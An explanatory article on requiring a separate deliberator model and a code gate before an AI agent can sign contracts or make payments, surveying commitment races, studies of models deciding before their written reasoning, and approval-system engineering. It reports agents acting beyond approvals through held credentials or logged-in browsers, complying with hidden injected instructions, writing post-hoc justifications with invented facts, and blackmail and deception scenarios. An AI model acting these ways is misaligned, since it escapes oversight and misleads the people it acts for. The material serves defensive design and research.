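# Requiring a separate model to deliberate before an AI agent can make a binding commitment

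## Hasty commitments and the case for a second model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world. With the right permissions, an agent can send offers, place orders and sign contracts, and some of those acts are hard or impossible to reverse. One proposed safeguard divides the power to perform them among three parts. An *actor* pursues the task, negotiates with the other side and proposes commitments. A separate *deliberator* considers each proposal and returns a *verdict*, which may be to approve, reject, amend or defer. The deliberator will usually be a second language model, but it could also be a panel of models or a person. The *gate*, a piece of ordinary program code, is the only part that can carry out a commitment, and it does so only on a valid approval.

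Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent has negotiated with a steel supplier all morning and is ready to sign a three-year contract at a fixed price. In the usual design the agent signs it, but in the divided design it can only file a request. A second model, the deliberator, reads the request and any documents the designers have chosen to supply, and the contract is signed only if the deliberator approves.

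This proposal draws on the economics of bargaining, research into how language models reason, and the engineering of approval systems, rather than on a single founding paper. Much of the experimental evidence comes from quizzes and coding tasks, which differ greatly from negotiations such as one over steel.

A model works from its *context*, the text available to it at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. It acts through *tool calls*, structured requests for the surrounding software to do something, such as search the web, run a calculation or make a payment. A modern model typically writes out some reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers or acts. The proposal rests on the concern that the model may make its decision before it writes the reasoning that is supposed to inform it.

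### Why committing first can pay

A binding commitment is an act that removes some of an agent's later options or attaches a heavy penalty to them. It sounds like a pure cost. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why it can also be a weapon. His buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Now a price of $17,000 would really cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the limit has become true. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. (Schelling adds that the seller could try to pay the third party to cancel the bet, so the commitment is only as strong as the cost of undoing it.)

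Game theorists often make the same point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses a little face (a payoff of −1, say) and the other gains a little (1). If both swerve, each gets 0. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −1,000. If one driver rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window in full view of the other, the other can only choose between −1 and −1,000, and so swerves.

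Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it go. Suppose each driver must decide whether to do it without knowing what the other has done, but a driver who keeps the wheel will find out in time to swerve. Let *p* be the chance that the other driver has thrown the wheel out. Throwing it out is then worth (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and keeping it is worth −*p*, so throwing it out is better only when *p* is below 1 in 1,000. If a crash is worth −5 instead of −1,000, the cut-off rises to 1 in 5. A blind commitment therefore looks attractive to a driver who thinks the other is slow or timid, but if both drivers think this, they crash.

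Schelling imagines a society in which an offer made with the words "cross my heart" binds absolutely, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. He also considers bargaining by letter, where the oath takes effect at signature. The buyer and seller may each sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to prices that do not match, and there is no sale.

AI systems could run into the same trouble with much more at stake. An April 2026 agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other side has done, both may lock in 60% before either finds out. A natural fix is a conditional commitment to demand 60% unless the other side has already made an incompatible demand. The group doubts that this is enough, because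 an AI might reason that others will be more likely to pressure it if it is willing to back down, and so stick with the unconditional demand.

### The commitment race

Such collisions might be rare accidents. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that incentives push capable agents towards them.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present choices came about. Such an agent will threaten a victim whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, because resisting would leave it worse off than giving in. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. In everyday life, concern for reputation restrains them, since a child who hands over lunch money today invites more bullying tomorrow. That restraint fails when the stakes are high enough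 or reputation matters little enough. An agent that commits early can then steer those that commit later, and because they can all see this, they all want to commit early.

"Early" here refers to how little an agent has learned when it chooses, not to clock time. An agent that studies its rival and discovers a commitment already in place will give way to it. Had the agent committed before looking, the rival might have had to give way instead. Thinking about the other side can therefore make an agent lose, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that agents will think before they bind themselves.

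Hasty commitments can conflict when two agents make them in ignorance of each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs think about game theory for a while, and then each rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other AI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two solutions can divide the same gains differently. When the AIs meet many years later, each takes the other for a bully, and neither can back out of all-out war.

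Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may fail to foresee a disaster that a human reader can see coming, and so fail to pick a better commitment. In his account, the agents have a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, but they weigh it against the motive to commit while they can still influence others. The second motive makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, when they may be less wise than the human reader, at least on the points that matter. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either pocketing the larger share of a growing pot or passing it on. Both do better if they keep passing for a while, but each has a reason to take the larger share before the other does.

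He also gave reasons to expect hasty commitments to be a worse problem with AIs than with people. An AI may be able to commit itself just by altering its code, and others may find that commitment easier to believe than a human oath.

Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and was not certain that the problem is a big one. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni wrote that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he found the usual arguments for that confidence weak. A fight may leave everyone involved worse off, yet an agent that is unsure about its rivals may still think it worth risking beforehand if its preferences or expectations are extreme enough.

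Laboratory subjects have done better than the theory would suggest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of players divide 12 euros, and in one version both players could make an irrevocable demand at the same moment. If the demands were incompatible, one player got 2 euros and the other got nothing. Most demands clustered around an even split, and by the late rounds the pairs wasted almost no money. This is evidence against any claim that the power to commit is ruinous by itself. But an even split of 12 euros is an obvious point to agree on, and Kokotajlo's two AIs fare badly because they lack one. It is also disputed whether AI agents would face much real time pressure, which affects how much harm a delay would do.

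### Why telling the agent to think first may not help

The simplest remedy is for the designers to instruct the actor, in its context, to deliberate before making any binding commitment. An actor given this instruction might write a page on the price, the term, the supplier's record and the risks, and conclude that it should sign, but it may have decided to sign before it started writing.

A model told to deliberate before it commits can write out reasoning that has no effect on its decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where a model determines its answer before the chain of thought, and calls that answer "pre-committed". *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses "epiphenomenal" for reasoning steps that leave the probability of the final answer unchanged.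 Ordinary training does little to prevent either. As *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) points out, it rewards a model for a correct final answer but not for using the written reasoning to reach it.

A model's deliberation is *perfunctory* when no reasoning it might have produced would have changed its decision. Perfunctory deliberation can be long, balanced and well written, and nobody can identify it from a single transcript, because the definition depends on what the model would have decided if it had reasoned differently.

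*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical meaning to what a model "might have produced". It cuts a chain of thought at a chosen sentence, has the model write the rest again many times, and compares the resulting decisions. It also distinguishes text the model could plausibly have written at that point from text a tester inserts from outside. In fictional scenarios where a model had the chance to blackmail someone, inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern from outside mostly changed little. Similar sentences from the model's own resampled reasoning changed considerably more, and in some cases stopped the blackmail. A tester who only inserted outside objections would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning had no effect on the decision.

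In one task, Cox and colleagues asked models to spot anachronisms in statements about history. When the researchers deleted the models' reasoning, the models mostly gave the same answer as before. When the researchers supplied a faulty argument for the opposite answer, every model switched more than half the time. So a model can settle on an answer before it reasons, and its reasoning may be perfunctory, yet an argument it did not write can still sway it. Adding a second model could therefore be both useful and risky, because an outside argument can change a settled answer even when the argument is bad.

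An agent's reasoning can also determine its decision and still be wrong. For example, the purchasing agent might work through the contract, misread the penalty clause and sign because of that mistake. A better model or a clearer document would help in that case, but making the decision depend more heavily on the reasoning would not.

Deliberation can be genuine even when it ends at the first answer. A lawyer who expects a standard lease to be fine, reads it and finds it fine has deliberated properly if a strange clause would have changed the advice. The test for a model is likewise whether, given the same first impression, its reasoning could have turned up something to overturn it. On easy questions, an early answer is often harmless. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measured how far a model's internal answer runs ahead of the one its text has so far revealed. The reasoning model R1 scored 0.417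 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and only 0.012 on GPQA-D, a set of much harder science questions. A three-year steel contract should resemble the hard questions, but exam results don't establish that a model will treat it as one.

### The argument for separation

The case for a second model comes down to four premises.

1. The actor may have pre-decided, that is, fixed its choice before its written reasoning begins.
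2. An actor without authority to commit cannot make its pre-decision binding.
3. The deliberator does not share that pre-decision.
4. The deliberator's verdict depends on its reasoning.

If all four hold, a commitment takes effect only after some reasoning that could have stopped it, even when the actor's own reasoning did not affect its decision.

Premise 1 claims only that pre-decision sometimes happens, and there is direct evidence that it does. For example, in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict models' tool calls from their internal activity before the written reasoning started. If the premise were false, the actor's own thinking would be enough, and the deliberator would duplicate it at extra expense.

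Premise 2 is close to true by construction, since only the gate can carry out a commitment. It fails wherever the actor has another way to commit. Schelling noted that a public declaration can bind a negotiator who would lose too much reputation by retreating from it, so an actor that can email the supplier may be able to bind the company without signing anything. Preventing this is a fairly tractable engineering problem.

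The contested premises are 3 and 4. Two copies of one model, given the same context, will probably lean the same way, and even a quite different model may pick up the actor's lean from a persuasive summary. The deliberator's verdict also may not depend on its reasoning. The deliberator will usually be a language model that writes a chain of thought, so every doubt about the actor's reasoning applies to the deliberator's as well, and adding a second model may only move the perfunctory reasoning from the actor to the deliberator.

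Either premise can fail while the other holds. A deliberator might not share the actor's bias but still judge instantly and come up with reasons afterwards. The company then gets a second opinion, which has some value, but no deliberation. Or the deliberator might actually deliberate, but from a brief that the actor has slanted, in which case the actor has still determined the outcome.

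## Evidence that models decide before they reason

The first premise of the argument for separation is that an actor may make its choice before it starts writing out its reasoning. A transcript alone cannot show whether this happens, so researchers have examined the internal workings of open-weight models and have altered the written reasoning to see whether the decision changes.

### Probes, steering and forced answers

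As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers. To build one, a researcher records the activations at a chosen point, such as just before the model starts to reason, and labels each recording with the decision the model went on to make. The probe learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability. If the probe can then predict decisions in cases it was not trained on, the activations at that point contained information about the decision.

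The usual score for a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability of a tool call to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A probe might detect something that correlates with a decision without influencing it. *Activation steering* tests for influence. The researcher averages the model's activations over cases where it did one thing and subtracts the average over cases where it did the other, which gives a direction **v**. In a new run, the researcher replaces the activations **h** with **h** + α**v**, where α sets the size of the change and a negative α reverses it. If this flips decisions much more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction, the model's decision depends on something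 along **v**.

*Forced answering* is a cruder method in which the researcher cuts the reasoning off partway and has the model immediately give its best answer. All three methods could also help audit a deliberator, but the studies here applied them to models working alone.

### Tool calls that are predictable before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied one choice, whether to call a tool, in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. One benchmark, When2Call, includes requests that the available tools cannot meet and requests that lack necessary details. The other, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple tool requests with requests that match none of the tools. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

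The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect again by its end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time, but the reasoning could still have changed some decisions.

Steering had large but uneven effects. The strongest steering towards a tool call made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the When2Call cases where it had originally made no call. Steering in the opposite direction stopped 49% of its calls. For GLM-Z1-9B, the corresponding figures were 21% and 11% on When2Call, and 79% and 58% on BFCL, where the steering was stronger. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

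In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" to Qwen3-4B, and the only tool available sets the playback volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it has no function for playing audio and tells the user so. The probe had given a tool call a probability of only 0.16. With steering, the model still notes that the tool adjusts volume and the request is about music. It then reasons that the user may want the song and that the volume tool is what it has, decides that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and does so. A reader of this reasoning would see that the model had considered the decisive objection, but the objection did not change its action.

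Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted the changes into categories. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, the response justified the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. Steering away from a tool call more often produced indecision. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model went back and forth over whether it also needed the state, wrote almost three times as much as before, and asked the user for more details instead of searching.

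These results show that a model can write a fluent defence of a choice forced on it. They are weaker evidence that the choice is normally final before the reasoning starts, because the software applied the push throughout the reasoning as well as before it. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned than when it answered directly. On When2Call, the push towards a tool call succeeded 62% of the time with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, allowing it should have made little difference. The push may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision.

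The probe results have a different weakness, because activations before the reasoning also encode the request. A request that matches no tool usually leads to no tool call, so a probe could succeed by detecting the mismatch, whether or not the model had settled on anything. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the words of the request would help to separate these possibilities, but the main results include no such comparison. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces a bias towards calling tools to the prompt scaffold, the standing text around a request, and finds that the meaning of the request can suppress this bias. So the signal the probe detects may partly reflect a default that the model can still revise. Even a default would matter for the purchasing agent, because signing a contract is a tool call and the agent's prompt probably describes both a signing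 tool and a deal to close.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Cox and colleagues looked for answers formed before reasoning in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models were trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason at length. The four tasks had yes-or-no answers. The models had to spot anachronisms, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The researchers recorded the models' activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning.

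They also tampered with each model's reasoning on 50 correctly answered questions per task. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed by a wrong argument |
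|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, raising the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. On anachronisms, reasoning made no difference to some models and lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Models may be less likely to settle on an answer before reasoning when they need the reasoning to find it.

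In the logical deduction row, removing the reasoning also changed few answers, although the probes had trouble predicting them. Some of those answers may have been available to the model in a form that a simple probe could not detect, so poor probe accuracy does not show that a model is undecided.

Steering flipped many of these models' answers, usually far more than random steering of the same size did. Sometimes the model's reasoning included a false premise that fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then answered that this statement was implausible. In such cases the written argument cannot have produced the answer. But steering continued while the model wrote its answer, and the paper acknowledges that this may have biased the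 answer directly.

*Reasoning Theater* followed two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. At each point it used three methods to predict the model's eventual answer:

- a probe, which reads the activations so far (simple linear probes failed at this, so the researchers used one that learns which tokens to weight most heavily);
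- forced answering;
- a monitor, which is another language model that reads the reasoning so far and names the answer it points to, if any.

DeepSeek-R1's scores of 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond are the average differences between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, and the monitor's accuracy rose toward the probe's over the rest of the reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the two improved together. The difference between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

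Some of the reasoning may still be unnecessary when the value is near zero. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident on GPQA-Diamond kept 97% of its accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, a good deal of the text came after the answer was available.

Some signs of hesitation seemed genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These responses contained less than half as many reversals, reconsiderations and sudden realisations per step as the others. In one of the others, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2. When it took into account that the question was about Python 3, its text and the probe's prediction changed together.

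Arithmetic is an even clearer case of models needing their reasoning to reach the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by stopping them after each step and asking for the answer. The models could give the correct answer after the first step on fewer than 4% of the problems they eventually solved.

An agent can also settle on an action partway through its reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, collect a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. Early in the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made, not much above the 0.25 expected from guessing. By the final quarter, this had risen to 0.92. The model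 switched its preferred move six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. Where it clearly stated its choice in the text, it had almost always settled on that choice earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. In this task, the first half of the reasoning seems to have affected the choice, while much of the second half described a choice the model had already made.

### Agents whose reasoning changes their actions

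If an agent's reasoning only justifies a decision it has already made, replacing it with different reasoning should not change what the agent does. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. An agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background program sometimes announced that it had switched a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The agent had to work that out from the history, which it could always see.

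Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning, 1.4% to 2.3% did, depending on how much earlier reasoning the agent could still see. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. The extra computing time alone does not explain the improvement. On a fixed set of saved situations, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut violations from 49% to 6% of attempts, while replacing that reasoning with the same number of dots left them at 47%. An accurate table of which files were locked reduced violations only to 32%, so the model also needed to connect the facts to what it was allowed to do.

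The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. With reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the choice to move the file changed in at most two pairs, so the agents acted on the reasoning even when the history contradicted it.

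This is strong evidence that the reasoning mattered, though it doesn't show that each step did. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to read off the stated answer instead of retracing the steps. Something similar may have happened with the files, because editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair. However, when the program had switched the lock since its state was last given, swapped reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, though it still redirected Qwen3-8B.

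Earlier reasoning was a poor substitute for new reasoning when circumstances changed. In 75 situations, the program locked a file after an earlier note had correctly recorded it as unlocked. Qwen3-8B, acting on its notes without new reasoning, moved the file anyway in 31 of the 75 situations. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if it reasoned carefully about an offer on Monday and the offer changed on Tuesday.

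Mouseli and Moayedi did not measure when the decision formed. Mendi and Bent (2026) measured this in *Why2Speak* for a different choice, whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. They tested Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC was still near that level three quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end.

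Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to output the decision directly. A probe on this version scored 0.997 at the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the classifier given only the words. When they let this version reason, it made worse decisions than the original model with reasoning. Training a model on decisions alone can therefore move the decision to the start and also damage the reasoning.

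The early result depends on the material. The 0.664 figure comes from short reconstructed exchanges, while in complete conversations the activations carried a modest early signal beyond the words. The content of the reasoning also had less influence than a simple test would suggest. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format. After controlling for that, seeing the first half of the real reasoning still made the model more likely to reach the same decision as it did with all of it, and this effect was small but statistically reliable.

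### Reasoning, conclusion and action in poker

A model can also announce a conclusion that its reasoning does not support, or do something other than what it announced. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these two failures in games of Texas Hold'em poker between language models.

The models rarely acted against their stated decisions. When they had to state the decision on a labelled line, their action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. An earlier estimate, made by a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Most of that gap was measurement error, because the models mention several possible moves before settling on one.

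The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. Wang asked Haiku to write down its *equity* (its estimated chance of winning) and its *pot odds* (the chance of winning it would need to justify a call), then the decision rule, then its decision. In one hand, it put its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167, and correctly restated that it should raise if equity exceeded pot odds by more than 0.05. The difference was 0.253, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

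Misapplied rules of this sort made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. The rest came from bad estimates or close calls. All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications erred on the side of caution. Bad arithmetic would have produced mistakes in both directions, so Haiku seems to have leaned towards caution despite its own calculation. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically and without caveats cut the misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

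Wang did not look at activations, so the lean could have been present from the start or arisen as the model wrote. For a system that checks commitments, the more important finding is that Haiku faithfully carried out the faulty conclusion, so comparing what an actor says it will do with what it does would catch almost none of these errors.

### What early predictability leaves open

Even when a probe can predict a model's decision, the reasoning may still affect it. An outsider may be able to predict that an accountant will reject a set of accounts, but the accountant still has to read them to find the fault. On the anachronism task, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, yet a wrong argument could still reverse most of those answers.

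It is also unclear what a probe detects once the reasoning is under way. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and probed them just before they wrote the name of a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified that name 97% of the time. A second probe at the same position, trained to find the eventual answer, succeeded 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the word the model is about to write rather than a decision, which may partly explain the sharp rise at the end of the reasoning in *Why2Speak*. On MMLU questions, with a different model and a different kind of probe, Han and colleagues found the opposite, with the final answer much easier to detect than the next candidate. This problem is less likely to explain the early tool-call results, because those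 probes were usually applied hundreds of tokens before the decision.

Difficulty accounts for much of the disagreement among the studies. Models tend to have the answer early when they can recall it, and later when they must combine several facts or keep track of changes. But difficulty depends on the model. *Reasoning Theater* found that MMLU answers were available much earlier in the largest DeepSeek model than in the smaller ones, so a stronger model may recall an answer that a weaker one has to reason out.

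Training also matters, though its effect is less clear. Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason. Its early answers were harder to predict on every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly affected them. Cox and colleagues suggest that such training makes answers depend more on the written reasoning. But Esakkiraja and colleagues also studied reasoning models, and they could predict those models' tool calls well. The kind of choice may explain the difference, because it is often clear from the request alone whether a suitable tool exists.

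The decision to sign a contract takes the form of a tool call, a yes-or-no choice of the kind that was predictable before any reasoning. But whether the contract is a good one is a hard question that depends on many facts, some of which may have changed during the negotiation. An actor could therefore reason properly about the price and the penalty clause without changing its initial inclination to sign.

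None of these studies tests a strategic commitment. Wang's poker players faced opponents, but the study measured whether their decisions were consistent, not when they made them. *The Point of No Return* (2026) comes closer, with models that could choose to deceive. It used classifiers to predict from partial reasoning when a model would commit to deception, in settings the classifiers had not seen. Classifiers using activations reached an AUROC of between 0.645 and 0.714, depending on the model, while the best one using only the text reached 0.544. The activations held some information that the text did not reveal, but far less than in the tool-call study. In a commitment race, an agent would also have an incentive to decide before it learned more, which none of these experiments gave a model.

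## Taking the power to commit away from the actor

If the purchasing agent leans towards signing before it has reasoned, this does little damage as long as it cannot sign. That is the second premise of the argument for separation, and designers can largely make it true. They have to decide which acts count as commitments, give the gate sole control over those acts, and have the gate check each approval at the moment the gate acts.

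### Which acts need approval

If an agent needed approval for everything, even looking up the price of steel would require a review. To decide which acts need approval, designers can ask whether anyone can undo the act, who can, what that would cost, and whether others will rely on the act in the meantime. An act needs approval if reversing it would cost more than a limit the company has set, or if only an outsider can reverse it and that outsider may rely on it.

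Who can undo an act is easy to overlook. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that make promises to members of a team in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* They adopted a rule from the theory of social commitments: only the person to whom a promise is owed, someone that person names, or someone whom the operator's policy authorises can release it, regardless of rank. A purchasing director can therefore cancel an internal order but not a promise to the supplier.

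| Act | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | Who may rely on it | Needs approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a three-year contract | The supplier, by agreeing to end it | Penalties and legal fees | The supplier, which reserves capacity | Always |
| Publicly threatening to drop a supplier | The company, but others will remember | Lost credibility | Other suppliers and customers | Always |
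| Paying a deposit | The company if it is refundable, otherwise the supplier | Anything from nothing to the full sum | The supplier | If non-refundable or above a set sum |
| Instructing a subagent | The company, until the subagent acts | Little at first, then the cost of reversing what the subagent did | Anyone the subagent deals with | If the subagent can make commitments |
| Casually promising to "take the first 500 tonnes" | The supplier | Goodwill, and possibly a legal claim | The supplier, if it plans production around the promise | Yes |

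A subagent is another model to which the actor hands part of its task. If the subagent can sign contracts, the actor can make a commitment by telling it to sign one, so the simplest policy is to give no subagent a power that the actor lacks.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents abstain when they should, uses a similar standard. It treats an irreversible action with substantial financial, reputational, medical or legal consequences as a reason for the agent to refuse or ask for confirmation. But the benchmark tests whether the agent identifies such actions itself, whereas a gate needs a list that its designers have written in advance.

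Where an act involves money, the list can use price bands. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), models negotiate on behalf of simulated clients. One client's agent may settle a medical bill for up to $2,650 without asking, must ask before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more. The models received these limits only as instructions, and an instruction to ask first is evidently not enough. In 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model, they made a deal in the middle band without asking or shared a protected document without permission.

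### Keeping the credential from the actor

To sign a contract or make a payment online, a program needs a credential, such as a password or an access token. When people did this work, the person who approved an action usually carried it out under their own login. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents separate approval from execution. The agent's process may hold the credential while a person reviews the action somewhere else, so the action can go ahead without that person's approval.

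Their remedy is *credential confinement*, which means that only the gate holds the credential. They describe three ways to arrange it:

- A trusted service issues the gate a short-lived token that works only for one transaction and one document.
- The network stops the actor from reaching the signing service directly, and a relay forwards a request only after it has checked the approval.
- The actor runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it can request a commitment but cannot read the credential.

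Designers can combine these measures, but all of them fail if the agent has another way to commit that the designers overlooked. For example, if the purchasing agent can use a browser in which a manager is already logged in, it can sign there. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding assistants typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so they could bypass any gate.

Confinement also protects against the other negotiating party, whose messages go straight into the actor's context. In Liu's benchmark, some of those messages contained hidden instructions, such as to reveal a passport number or accept an offer. The models complied in 5% to 57% of the negotiations in which such an instruction arrived. An actor misled this way can still file a bad request, but without the credential it cannot sign the contract itself.

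The guarded-commit design stores each approval, along with the evidence the reviewer saw, in a ledger that programs can add to but not alter. Before acting, the gate checks that the work passed through the required approval step, that the reviewer applied the policy fixed at the start, and that the document is identical to the approved one. If the reviewer amended the document, the approval covers only the amended version. So when the deliberator rewrites a penalty clause in the steel contract, the gate can sign the new text but not the actor's original.

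The design also lets the system reuse an earlier decision or replace a review with a rule if the policy permits it, but the evidence suggests caution. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. One rule, which let short, apparently low-risk machine translations skip review, avoided a further 8% of the translation reviews. In roughly 63% of those cases, however, the original reviewer had not simply approved the draft. A company that exempts "routine" contracts could make the same mistake. The replay did not test whether the gate can confine an agent, since no live agent tried to get around it.

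### What the gate checks when it acts

Some time will pass between the deliberator's verdict and the signature, and the supplier may send a new draft in between. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*, under which the system checks the approval in the same indivisible step as the act. For the steel contract, the main conditions are:

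1. The approval covers this exact act, including the supplier, the price and the full text.
2. It has not expired, and nobody has withdrawn it.
3. The facts on which it rests still hold. For example, the draft is still the current one.
4. It works only once, so the actor cannot use one approval to sign two contracts.

Any steps on which the act depends must also be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the task.

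The gate must find a single approval that meets all the conditions, not just check that each condition is met by some approval. Suppose the deliberator approves draft 7 of the contract. The supplier then sends draft 8, which the deliberator approves but later rejects after finding a problem. The approval of draft 7 is still in force. If the gate checks separately that some approval is in force and that some approval matches the current draft, the approval of draft 7 passes the first check and the withdrawn approval of draft 8 passes the second. The gate then signs draft 8 although no valid approval covers it.

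The check and the act must be one step because someone could withdraw the approval between them. This is harder when one service stores approvals and another signs contracts. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*, a temporary permission for one exact act, which the signing service uses up as it signs. Withdrawing the approval may have no effect until the reservation expires, so reservations should be short. In tests, the checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

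The bigger drawback is false rejection. If an approval depends on every detail of a record, a change to an irrelevant detail cancels it. This caused some of the refusals in Santos-Grueiro's experiments. In a negotiation where the draft changes every hour, designers would need to specify which changes matter. If they leave out one that does, the gate will sign when it shouldn't.

Approvals have failed in both ways in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, a user approved a command as displayed, and the product ran it with extra arguments that weren't shown. In the other five, something changed after the approval, as when someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. Thirteen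 of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are a poor guide to how common each failure is.

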